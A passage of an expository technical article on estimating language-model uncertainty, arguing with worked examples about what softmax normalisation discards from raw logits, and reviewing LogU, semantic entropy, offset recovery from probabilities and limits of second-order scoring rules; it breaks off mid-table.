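# Logit-level uncertainty and softmax probability: what normalisation discards from a language model's raw scores

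## Logits, probabilities and two kinds of uncertainty

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Uncertainty measures for language models are meant to estimate, from quantities like these, how likely an answer is to be wrong. Most start from the probabilities, but since 2025 a group of methods has started from the logits instead, on the argument that softmax discards useful information.

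### From hidden state to token

A language model passes a vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts uncertainty methods by where along this path they measure it. The hidden state h is the output of the last layer after a final rescaling, and is usually a few thousand numbers long. The output matrix W, also called the unembedding, has one row of the same length for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with h, so the vector of all logits is z = Wh. Logits can be positive or negative and have no natural unit.

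Softmax exponentiates every logit, which makes it positive, and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. After the words "The capital of Australia is", its hidden state is h = (2, 1).

| Token | Row of W | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (1, 2) | 4 | 54.60 | 0.705 | −0.35 |
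| Sydney | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.259 | −1.35 |
| Melbourne | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.035 | −3.35 |

The exponentials add up to about 77.4. The logarithm of that sum, 4.35, is the log-partition. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the log-partition, so Canberra's is 4 − 4.35 = −0.35. Logits of 14, 13 and 11 would produce the same three probabilities, because the log-partition would also rise by 10.

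A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, here Canberra. Random sampling would pick Canberra about 70% of the time and Sydney about 26%. The chosen token is added to the text and the computation runs again for the next position, so the probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Training sets the weights in W and in all the layers, mostly through the task of predicting the next token of existing text. The training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the log-probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The toy model's loss would be 0.35 if that token were "Canberra" and 1.35 if it were "Sydney". Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to raise the logit of the token that came next and lower the others, most strongly those with a high probability. When the same context has different continuations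 in different texts, the average loss is lowest if the probabilities match the proportions in which the continuations occur.

Entropy measures how spread out the resulting distribution is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The toy model's entropy is 0.71, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability and 1.10, the logarithm of 3, if all three tokens were equally likely. A common way to score a whole answer is to average the entropy over its tokens.

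### Uncertainty in the question and uncertainty in the model

A spread-out distribution can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, for example when several answers are right or the outcome depends on chance. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. A person may hesitate between several answers when asked for a prime number or for the birthplace of an obscure medieval bishop, but is likely to be wrong only about the birthplace.

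A standard way to separate the two requires more than one model. Suppose two copies of a model, trained from different random starts, are given a question with two possible answers. If both copies give each answer 50%, the average distribution is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69. If one copy gives the first answer 100% and the other gives the second answer 100%, the average distribution and its entropy are the same. But the entropy within each copy is 0.69 in the first case and 0 in the second. The Bayesian decomposition takes the average entropy within the copies as the aleatoric part, and the rest of the average distribution's entropy as the epistemic part. This remainder is the mutual information between the output and the model's parameters, which is how much one would learn about the answer from being told which copy is right.

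Measuring disagreement between versions of a model is rarely practical for large language models, which have too many parameters for anyone to train or approximate many versions. A single pass through one model yields only one distribution, so there is nothing to compare it with.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Liang and colleagues discuss how it depends on the setting. Two classes that overlap on one measured feature look irreducibly uncertain, but measuring a second feature may separate them, which would show that the uncertainty came from a lack of knowledge. They also report that several recent works reject the classical interpretation for language models. Still, the argument over logits relies only on the contrast between a question with many good answers and a model that does not know the answer.

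### A president's name and the fate of the universe

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) begin with that contrast in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence*. Their method, LogU (LogTokU in later versions, for "logits-induced token uncertainty"), scores each token from its raw logits. To motivate it, they asked two questions of LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta.

One is a request for the name of a president. The model's reply begins by introducing a historical American president, and the next token is the name. "Barack" is the most probable, with a probability of only 0.377. The next three candidates have 0.202, 0.178 and 0.178, and the entropy is 2.03. (LLaMA-2 splits "Barack" into several tokens, but the paper treats names as single tokens to keep the example readable.) The other question is where the evolution of the observable universe will ultimately lead. The top token has a probability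 of 0.828 and the runner-up 0.136, and the entropy is 0.68. The candidates shown are "singularity" and three variants of "heat death".

By top probability or entropy, LLaMA-2 is therefore uncertain about a piece of common knowledge and fairly certain about an unsolved problem in physics. Ma and colleagues consider this backwards. They explain the result by saying that the model has learned the names of many presidents, which must share a total probability of 1, but only one hypothesis about the universe, which receives nearly all of it.

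They attribute the problem to a difference between language models and ordinary classifiers. A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has mutually exclusive options, so a low top probability is a reasonable warning. In language, several next tokens can be correct, but cross-entropy training still makes their probabilities compete. A training text that continues with "Barack" lowers the probability of "George", and vice versa, so the maximum probability each correct answer can reach falls as the training data contain more of them.

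Low probability is also harmless in more ordinary cases. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a model that produces the word "At" with a probability of 0.252 while reasoning. Another word would have worked equally well, and the paper does not treat that position as a likely source of doubt about the reasoning.

Ma and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain what could distinguish the presidents example from real ignorance. One model sees a question three times in training, with the answers a, b and c. Another sees it 3,000 times, with the answers divided among the same three. Both may give each answer a third of the probability, but the second has far more evidence, a term they borrow from evidential deep learning, an earlier approach to classifiers. Evidence is a non-negative amount of support for each option, and it can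 be large for several options at once. Ma and colleagues hold that training accumulates this evidence in the logits, and that softmax keeps the proportions between the options but loses the amount.

The claim at issue is that normalisation discards the strength of the evidence, which would distinguish "I do not know" from "I know more than one answer". For this to be true, the softmax function must drop some quantity, and in trained models that quantity must track how much the model has learned about each question. The thought experiment assumes the second condition, and the two LLaMA-2 distributions provide no evidence about it because they contain only probabilities, not logits.

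Other papers soon adopted the idea. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which shares authors with the LogU paper, uses it to build a score for whole answers. *INSIGHT* (2025) applies it in robotics to recognise when a robot should ask for help. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states without qualification that softmax eliminates the absolute scale of the evidence, while *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) says more cautiously that softmax "may discard" the strength of the evidence. All four cite the LogU paper in support, so the repetition adds little independent evidence.

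### What a cheap score would be worth

The practical interest is in detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. A well-known method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups. Only differences in meaning then count as uncertainty, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" are treated as the same answer.

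This requires ten extra generations for each question, plus the work of comparing them. Zhu and colleagues order the available methods by how much computation they need. Sampling multiplies the computation for an answer by the number of samples. Reading a score from the logits or probabilities of one answer adds almost no computation, and some scores need only the answer's opening tokens, or only the prompt. A one-pass score also describes the particular answer that the user sees, whereas a sampling score describes a set of answers.

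Researchers usually compare such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as less reliable than a random right one, with ties counting half. Suppose two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six wrong–right pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50%, as does a score that is the same for every answer.

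AUROC uses only the order of the scores, which makes it convenient for comparing logits with probabilities, since the two are on different scales. For the same reason, a high AUROC does not tell a user at what score to flag an answer. The result also depends on who or what decides which answers are right. Liang and colleagues point out that researchers use different criteria, from exact wording to equivalent meaning, often without stating them, and then compare the results as if they were alike.

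Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 79.0% for semantic entropy, which requires several sampled answers, against 69.1% for an entropy that ignores meaning. In August 2026 Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, got similar performance from one greedy answer. They took the 100 most probable candidates for the first token that carries content, skipping spaces and phrases like "Answer:", and computed how concentrated the probability was. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions, this measure averaged 82.0%, against 79.3% for agreement in meaning among ten samples, with roughly one eleventh of the computation for generating answers. The advantage was statistically significant in three of the six combinations, so they describe the result as a match.

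Their score uses probabilities, after softmax. A raw-logit method therefore has to find errors that a probability-based score requiring equally little compute misses, since low compute alone does not justify using it. It also needs access to the logits, which most commercial models do not provide, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

Repeated sampling and first-token confidence do little to detect a false answer that a model gives every time with high probability, a limitation noted in the papers behind both methods. Ma and colleagues report in *Semantic Energy* that, in some datasets, the answer is wrong for nearly half of the questions on which all sampled answers agree in meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for all questions in this group. If the logits do reflect how much evidence lies behind an answer, they could still separate the well-supported answers in the group from those the model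 merely repeats.

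## Working out what softmax removes

Adding 10 to every logit of the toy model left its three probabilities unchanged. The same is true for any constant c and any vocabulary, because adding c multiplies every exponential by exp(c), above and below the fraction line:

exp(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(c) exp(zᵢ) / (exp(c) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pᵢ

Standard software relies on this. It subtracts the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating, because the exponential of a large logit could exceed the largest number the computer can store.

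Softmax removes nothing else. When one probability is divided by another, the denominators cancel, so the ratio depends only on the gap between the two logits:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

Suppose two logit vectors z and z′ give the same probabilities. Then the gap between any two tokens' logits is the same in both vectors, so z′ᵢ − z′ⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ. Rearranging gives z′ᵢ − zᵢ = z′ⱼ − zⱼ, so z′ differs from z by the same amount at every token. Two logit vectors therefore give the same probabilities exactly when they differ by one constant. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* for a table of logits with one row per context, where each row can have its own constant.

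For a vocabulary of V tokens, softmax preserves V − 1 numbers' worth of the information in the V logits. For the LLaMA models, which have 32,000 tokens, that is 31,999. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) describe this geometrically in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In a space with one axis per token, softmax maps all points on a line parallel to the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1) to the same distribution, and points on different such lines to different distributions.

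### Gaps and spread survive

Two common claims overstate this loss. One is that probabilities preserve only the ranking of the logits, and the other is that softmax discards how spread out the logits are. Three pairs of logits are enough to check both.

| Logits | Mean | Gap | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18 | 19 | 2 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| 30, 28 | 29 | 2 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| 40, 36 | 38 | 4 | 0.98, 0.02 |

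The ranking is the same in all three rows but the probabilities differ, so the probabilities must preserve more than the ranking. Adding 10 to both logits in the first pair does not change the probabilities. Doubling both logits does, because it widens the gap between them from 2 to 4. In general, the logits and the log-probabilities have the same standard deviation, because the two lists differ only by a constant.

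The word "scale" causes some of the confusion. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* states that softmax eliminates the absolute scale of the evidence. This is correct if "scale" means the offset shared by all logits at a position, but wrong if it means a factor that multiplies them.

The surviving spread also has some relation to uncertainty. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) sorts the logits at each position from highest to lowest and fits the line

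z₍ᵣ₎ = μ − α log r

where r is the rank. The slope α measures how quickly the logits fall, and adding a constant to all of them changes μ but not α. Across 40 pairings of a model with a book, steeper slopes went with lower entropy (a correlation of −0.33) and, more weakly, with a lower loss on the token that actually came next (−0.21). Anyone with the log-probabilities can compute this slope, so a method that uses it gains nothing from raw logits.

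In the thought experiment with 3 and 3,000 training examples, dividing the counts by their total gives the same proportions for counts of 2 and 1 as for counts of 2,000 and 1,000. If the counts themselves were the logits, softmax would instead give 0.73 and 0.27 for the first pair, and practically 1 and 0 for the second. Softmax removes the total only if the logits behave like logarithms of the counts. A thousandfold increase in the data then adds log 1,000, or about 6.9, to every logit, and softmax removes that addition. So softmax can hide the amount of evidence only to the extent that it appears in the model's logits as a shared addition.

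### Splitting a logit into two parts

As a token's log-probability is its logit minus the log-partition, here called L, every logit is a sum of two parts:

zᵢ = log pᵢ + L

Each logit is the token's log-probability plus the log-partition L, which is the same for every token at a given position. Any score computed from the raw logits at that position is therefore a function of the log-probabilities and L. In the toy model, the mean of the two largest logits is 3.5, which is the mean of the corresponding log-probabilities (−0.85) plus L (4.35). Any information in a raw-logit score that is not in the probabilities must come from L.

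But L is not purely offset either. Let m be the mean of the logits. Taking exp(m) out of the sum gives

L = m + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − m)

The last term depends only on the centred logits, which are the logits minus their mean. It equals minus the mean log-probability, so a user can compute it from the output of softmax. In the toy model, m is 2.67 and the last term is 1.68. The log-partition can be large because all the logits are high or because a few are far above the mean. Softmax removes only the evidence of the first, so a finding that the log-partition predicts errors would not by itself show that the offset predicts them.

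Centred logits can be computed without the raw logits, because centring the log-probabilities gives the same vector, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) point out in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. For the toy model, both methods give 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines a model's logits as mean-centred, so its results about "logits" concern only what softmax keeps.

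Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) observed the same invariance in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*. They asked models to write out probabilities for a set of labels, and wanted to adjust the models' confidence with temperature scaling, which divides logits by a constant τ before applying softmax. They had no logits, so they used log p + c, where p is the written probability and c is the same constant for every label. Setting c to 0 or to 1 gave the same results, because dividing by τ leaves c/τ in every label's score, and softmax removes any constant that all the scores share.

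### One model, many output matrices

The offset has a further peculiarity, which comes from the output matrix. Take any vector a of the same length as the hidden state, and subtract it from every row of W. Each token's new logit is

(wᵢ − a)·h = wᵢ·h − a·h

The term a·h does not depend on the token, so it shifts all logits at the position by the same amount and leaves every probability unchanged. This is true for every hidden state, and therefore for every text the model could read or write.

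With a = (−5, 0), the toy model's rows become (6, 2), (6, 1) and (5, 1). The size of the shift depends on the hidden state, as a second position with h = (1, 2) shows:

| | h = (2, 1) | h = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits, original rows | 4, 3, 1 | 5, 3, 2 |
| Logits, shifted rows | 14, 13, 11 | 10, 8, 7 |
| Probabilities, either way | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 |

The top logit is 4 at the first position and 5 at the second with the original rows, but 14 and 10 with the shifted rows. A user who sees only the model's text or probabilities could not tell the two matrices apart, yet they rank the two positions differently by raw logit. Since AUROC depends only on ranking, re-centring the output matrix is a natural test for any raw-logit score.

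There are infinitely many choices of a, so one model has infinitely many equivalent sets of raw logits. The cross-entropy loss is the same for all of them, although other features of training can favour one set over another. The equivalence holds only if the logits go straight into softmax, so it fails for models such as Gemma 4 that first compress them with a soft cap.

Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) use this freedom in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*. Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits, here four instead of sixteen. The output matrix is worth compressing because the computer must read all of it for every token it generates. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, compressing it cut generation time by 10.8%. But rounding the weights distorts the predictions, and the distortion differs between equivalent matrices because their entries lie at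 different distances from the values that four bits can represent.

Their method computes the mean μ of all the rows and subtracts tμ from each row, so t = 0 keeps the original matrix and t = 1 centres it. For each model they tried 14 values of t between −2 and 8, and chose the one whose rounded matrix best reproduced the original predictions on separate validation texts. They measured the match by KL divergence, the average log-ratio of original to new probabilities, weighted by the original ones. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

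In the models without a soft cap, the shifted matrices matched the original predictions before rounding to within a KL divergence of about 10⁻⁹, as the algebra requires. After simple rounding to four bits, Phi-4-mini's divergence on test texts was 1.23 with the original matrix, 0.81 with the centred one and 0.35 at t = 4, the coefficient the search selected. Other models needed other values, such as 1 for XGLM and −0.5 for Qwen3.5.

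The shift changes the offset more than its small coefficient suggests. The mean logit at a position is μ·h before the shift and (1 − t) μ·h after it. At t = 4, the shift multiplies each mean by −3, so means of 2 and 5 become −6 and −15. This reverses the order of all positions by mean logit but leaves every probability unchanged. A raw-logit score could therefore rank the same answers differently when applied to the original Phi-4-mini and to the shifted version.

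Rounding then adds errors to the offset. With one rounding method that Kadav and colleagues tested, 27.5% of the squared logit error at t = 4 was common to all tokens, compared with 4.1% for the original matrix. Softmax removes this shared error, so a developer who judges a compressed model by its predictions has no reason to notice or correct it.

### Recovering the offset from the probabilities

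Softmax alone cannot be inverted. However, a model's V logits are the product Wh, and h has far fewer entries than there are tokens (4,096 against 32,000 in the smallest LLaMA). This redundancy can make it possible to recover the offset.

In the toy model, Canberra's row (1, 2) is the sum of Sydney's (1, 1) and Melbourne's (0, 1). Canberra's logit is therefore the sum of the other two at every position, as in 4 = 3 + 1. Someone who has W and the log-probabilities, but not the logits, can put the identity into that relation:

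log p(Canberra) + L = log p(Sydney) + L + log p(Melbourne) + L

Cancelling one L leaves L = −0.35 + 1.35 + 3.35 = 4.35. Adding this to the log-probabilities restores the logits 4, 3 and 1. The gaps between the logits also determine the hidden state h. Canberra's row minus Sydney's is (0, 1), and their logits differ by 1, so the second entry of h is 1. Sydney's row minus Melbourne's is (1, 0), and their logits differ by 2, so the first entry is 2.

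For a model of any size, let **1** be the vector of V ones. The identity then reads

log p = Wh − L**1**

These are V equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d entries of h and the number L. Suppose two solutions, (h, L) and (h′, L′), fit the same log-probabilities. Subtracting one from the other gives W(h − h′) = (L − L′)**1**. If L and L′ differ, dividing by L − L′ shows that W times some vector equals **1**, so **1** lies in the column space of W. If **1** is outside the column space, only one value of L is possible, and it determines the offset.

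The exception occurs when some vector u satisfies Wu = **1**, which requires every token's row of W to have the same dot product with u. Moving the hidden state from h to h + cu then raises every logit by c and changes no probability. The column space of W has at most d dimensions in a V-dimensional space, so **1** would almost never lie exactly in it unless some mechanism pushed the rows into this arrangement. Even then, most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the output matrix, apart from a learned adjustment, and at most two points on the line h + cu can meet that constraint.

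This does not contradict the freedom to shift the rows. Combining the same three log-probabilities with the shifted matrix gives the same hidden state, (2, 1), but L = 14.35 instead of 4.35. The probabilities determine the hidden state, and the matrix then determines the offset for that state.

The claim that softmax destroys the strength of the evidence therefore holds only for someone who has just the probabilities. For someone who also has the weights, the complete list of probabilities generally determines the raw logits. Recovering them this way has little practical use in scoring answers, because anyone with the weights could read the logits directly. But it means that a raw-logit score need not contain information that is absent from the full distribution. The score can still use a quantity that entropy and top probability, computed without the weights, leave out.

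Hidden states can be recovered from real models' outputs. In a 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues took log-probabilities from four open-weight models, including Olmo 2 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and applied an inverse of each model's final layer. Once the learned adjustment is undone, a correctly recovered state should have the fixed length imposed by the rescaling. The inverse for the model that had produced the output always gave the state closest to this length, by several orders of magnitude. They used the test to identify which model an output came from, but it works only if the hidden state is recovered correctly.

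In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove that the differences between log-probabilities are a linear function of the hidden state h, so someone without the weights can recover h only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. They used the resulting compressed vectors to reconstruct hidden prompts. Their system recovered 27.0% of prompts exactly from a single generation step of Llama 2, compared with 26.6% for an earlier system that used the full list of log-probabilities. The compressed vectors therefore seem to keep the information this task needs, but the offset can't be recovered from them, because converting them to raw logits requires W.

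### How rounding limits the recovery

Computers store log-probabilities with limited precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a log-probability of about −20 can be off by 0.06. How much such errors matter depends on how close **1** is to the column space. Let r be the part of **1** that W cannot produce, meaning its component perpendicular to the column space. Taking the dot product of r with both sides of the equation for log p removes Wh and leaves

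L = −(r·log p) / (r·r)

An error vector e in the log-probabilities can change this result by as much as |e| / |r|, so errors have little effect when r is long. As **1** approaches the column space, r shrinks towards zero and rounding can change the result by more than the offset itself, even though exact arithmetic would still recover the offset.

Linear dependence between token rows causes similar problems. In principle, d + 1 log-probabilities are enough to compute the compressed vector, but Nazir and colleagues got better results from d + 100 randomly chosen tokens than from the first d in the vocabulary. They suspect that some of the first d tokens have almost linearly dependent rows and so provide too little independent information.

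The hidden state can lose precision without affecting the offset. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) estimated the hidden size of several models from their logits. Their estimates were at most slightly off, except for GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 dimensions instead of 768. They traced this to the model, which effectively uses only 757. The other 11 directions have almost no effect on any logit, so losing them does not harm the offset. Losing a direction does harm the offset if that direction moves all logits together and leaves the gaps between them almost unchanged.

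A model would also need such a direction to record the amount of evidence separately from the probabilities, because otherwise any change to the offset would also change some of the probabilities. A model that has one can raise the offset with little or no effect on its predictions, and the offset is then hard to recover from rounded output.

### What the top few log-probabilities reveal

Users of commercial models see much less than the full list. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues reported that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to log-probabilities, for a handful of models and only through workarounds. Such an interface typically returns log-probabilities for the top few tokens, for example five.

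A user can compute the exact logit gaps between the returned tokens from their probabilities, as well as the combined probability of all the other tokens. If the top five probabilities add up to 0.96, the remaining 0.04 could belong to one more token or be divided among thousands, so the entropy of the whole distribution remains uncertain. A common workaround is to rescale the returned probabilities so they add up to 1 and compute their entropy.

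A score can be useful without access to the offset. In *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the top 50 tokens at each step. They added the entropy to a measure of how much the distribution had changed since the previous step, and took the highest value in each answer as its score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 66% to 74%.

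The user could fill in part of the missing tail using the regular shape of the logits. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* reports that, in four models, a few exact top logits plus the intercept and slope of the fitted line approximately reproduce the full distribution by rank. The user would still have to estimate the line, and would not learn which token has which rank. They also could not recover the offset L from the line, because fitting it to log-probabilities instead of logits leaves the slope unchanged and lowers the intercept by L, which is unknown.

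Five log-probabilities would be too few even if the weights were known. The linear method described above needs at least as many log-probabilities as unknowns, and a model with a hidden size of 4,096 has 4,097 unknowns. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues put the requirement at around 4,600 of its 100,277 tokens, based on an estimate of its hidden size.

Some interfaces used to let users get around the short list by adding a bias to the logit of any token they chose, which pushed it into the top five. Carlini and colleagues did this for four tokens at a time, always alongside the same reference token, and subtracted the known bias from the results. On average, the logits they recovered agreed with the true ones to 23 bits of precision, but only relative to the reference token, whose own logit they had to set to zero. They call this "the best we can hope for". After they disclosed the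 method, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive.

More queries would not have revealed the offset, because the interface returns identical log-probabilities for two output matrices that differ by the same vector in every row, whatever the prompt or bias.

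## Telling ignorance from many good answers

Softmax removes only the offset that all logits at a position share. When the probabilities cannot distinguish ignorance from many good answers, a raw-logit score can do so only if this offset differs between a question the model can answer well and one it can barely answer. The thought experiment behind LogU describes such a pair of questions.

### Three examples or three thousand

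Ma and colleagues compare a question with 3 training examples to one with 3,000, both divided among the same three answers. Suppose each answer appeared once in the first case and 1,000 times in the second. If answer i appeared nᵢ times in N examples, the average cross-entropy loss on the question is

−(1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ log pᵢ = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ, where qᵢ = nᵢ/N

The average loss depends on the counts only through their proportions, which are a third each in both cases. It is lowest, at log 3 (about 1.10), when the model gives each answer a third of the probability. The total loss over all examples is larger in the second case (3,296 against 3.3), but multiplying the loss by 1,000 does not change which probabilities minimise it.

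This optimum determines the gaps between the logits but not their offset. If the vocabulary had only these three tokens, logits of (0, 0, 0) and (7, 7, 7) would both reach the lowest loss, for either question. A model could have the higher logits on the question it saw three times. The loss does not reward a model for recording the number of examples in the offset. If frequent questions do end up with a higher offset, something else must cause it, such as the starting weights, the steps that training takes or an added penalty on large weights.

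The argument depends on training reaching the optimum for both questions, which is unlikely for one seen three times. Suppose 1,000 candidate tokens start with equal logits, and each example changes the logits directly by one gradient step of size 1. The three answers together start with 0.3% of the probability, and have 0.8% after three examples and about 99.9% after 3,000. The entropy is still about 6.9 after three examples but about 1.1 after 3,000, so it would flag the rare question without the raw logits.

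Real models share their weights across all questions, so training on similar questions also helps with a rare one, but exposure still matters. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) compared models' answer distributions with reference distributions estimated from Wikipedia. The two were closer for questions whose facts appear more often in Wikipedia. Probabilities can therefore reflect exposure, but a user still has to work out why a distribution is flat.

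### Three causes of a low top probability

| Cause | Example question | Competing candidates | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several right answers | Name one princess in *Frozen* | Elsa, Anna | Give either |
| Several wordings of one answer | What is the capital of France? | "Paris", "It's Paris" | Treat them as one answer |
| Ignorance | Where was an obscure bishop born? | Several plausible towns | Look it up or decline |

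If a model divides its probability evenly among N equally good answers, each has a probability of 1/N and a negative log-probability of log N. With ten answers, that is 2.30 for each, even though all ten are correct.

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, observed this competition in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The highest probability at a correct answer's first token fell as the number of right answers grew, but the sum of the top five probabilities stayed roughly constant. This supports Ma and colleagues' explanation of the presidents example. It also suggests using that sum as a simple alternative to raw logits, since it can be computed from softmax probabilities. However, they measured the sum only for correct answers, so their results do not establish that it is lower for wrong ones.

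Different wordings of the same answer compete for probability in the same way, an effect Holtzman and colleagues named surface form competition in 2021. A model may divide its probability among synonyms, spellings or ways of starting a sentence, and a wrong answer with only one common wording can then score higher than any wording of the right one. The next-token distribution may be flat even when nearly all the probability goes to wordings of a single answer.

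A question can also have several right answers because it is vague. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" could be answered with 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) treats vague questions as a separate category because the useful response is to ask what the user means. In the paper's tests, models almost always picked one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. The resulting distribution can be sharp even when the question is unclear.

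### Why one prediction cannot settle the cause

Tomov and colleagues prove a general version of this ambiguity. They treat each distinct meaning as one answer and let p be the model's distribution over the answers and p\* the true one. The model's expected loss then has two parts:

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

The entropy H(p\*) of the true distribution p\* is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the divergence of the prediction p from p\* is the epistemic part. For any prediction p over K answers, the epistemic part is zero if p\* equals p. If the least probable answer in p is the only right one, the epistemic part is minus the logarithm of that answer's probability. This is at least log K, because the smallest of K probabilities cannot exceed 1/K. For p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the epistemic part could be 0 or 1.61. Any score computed from p alone has the same value in both cases.

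The problem is hard to see on ordinary benchmarks because most of their questions have one right answer. The epistemic part is then minus the log-probability of that answer. If the model splits its probability equally between two answers, the epistemic part is at least 0.69 whichever is right, so high entropy guarantees a large epistemic part. Low entropy makes a small epistemic part likely, but not certain, if the model's average loss is low.

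The proof does not show that raw logits would do better. It keeps the model's output fixed and lets the truth vary, and the same argument works for any score computed from the model alone, including one that uses the offset. A regularity in trained models can help, such as a tendency for some internal quantity to be larger where the model has learned more. Experiments are needed to test whether the offset has this tendency.

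### Why single labels do not reward admitting ignorance

One remedy would be to train a model to express its ignorance through a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over possible answer distributions. A common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which is defined by one count per answer. Adding one to each count in the thought experiment gives every answer an expected probability of 1/3 in both cases. The standard deviation of that probability is 0.18 after three examples and 0.009 after 3,000, so only the spread reflects the amount of data.

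Evidential deep learning trains classifiers to output such distributions from ordinary labelled examples. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss function could reward a model for reporting these distributions honestly. Cross-entropy does this for ordinary probabilities, because its expected value is lowest when the model reports the probabilities it believes. A loss is strictly proper if the honest report is the only one that minimises its expected value.

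A coin toss illustrates the difficulty with second-order distributions. One forecaster is certain that the coin is fair. Another believes that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. Both give heads a probability of 50%, so if the loss compares a forecaster's report with a single toss, any given report has the same expected loss for both. The best report for one is therefore also best for the other, and no such loss can make honesty the only best choice for both.

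Bengs and colleagues conclude that there seems to be no strictly proper loss for second-order distributions. They attribute this to the training data, which contain labels but never the underlying probabilities, so the loss must score a distribution over probabilities using only labels. Their theorem covers two broad classes of loss, one that encourages overconfident reports and one, including losses used in several evidential methods, that encourages reports that are too flat. The theorem is too strong as stated for the first class, because it also excludes losses for which an honest report is one of several equally good choices. One such loss is the squared error of the average prediction, which in the coin example is lowest for every report that averages to 50%, including both honest ones.

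The limit applies to learning from single labels. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) points out that distillation uses a different kind of loss, which compares the network's second-order distribution with another one. Bengs and colleagues infer that learning a second-order distribution has to be Bayesian, starting from a prior that influences the model's final uncertainty estimate.

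Language models learn from one next token at a time, so the limit applies to them. An offset could still grow with exposure as a side effect of training, but a low loss does not show that a Dirichlet distribution computed from a trained model's logits reliably measures ignorance.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Other methods obtain more information than one next-token distribution contains. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, addresses the competition between wordings. A separate language-inference model checks the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. A group's probability is the sum of the probabilities p(s | x) of its distinct answers s to the question x:

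p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over the answers s in group c

The method then rescales the probabilities of the sampled groups so they add up to 1, and computes their entropy.

Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, object to the rescaling. They give two invented cases for a question about whose coronation William Walton's march "Crown Imperial" was written for:

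| Sampled answers | Probability, case 1 | Probability, case 2 | Rescaled, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "george vi", "george VI" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| "queen elizabeth ii" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| "queen elizabeth" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| "edward viii" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Everything not sampled | 0.20 | 0.60 | not counted |

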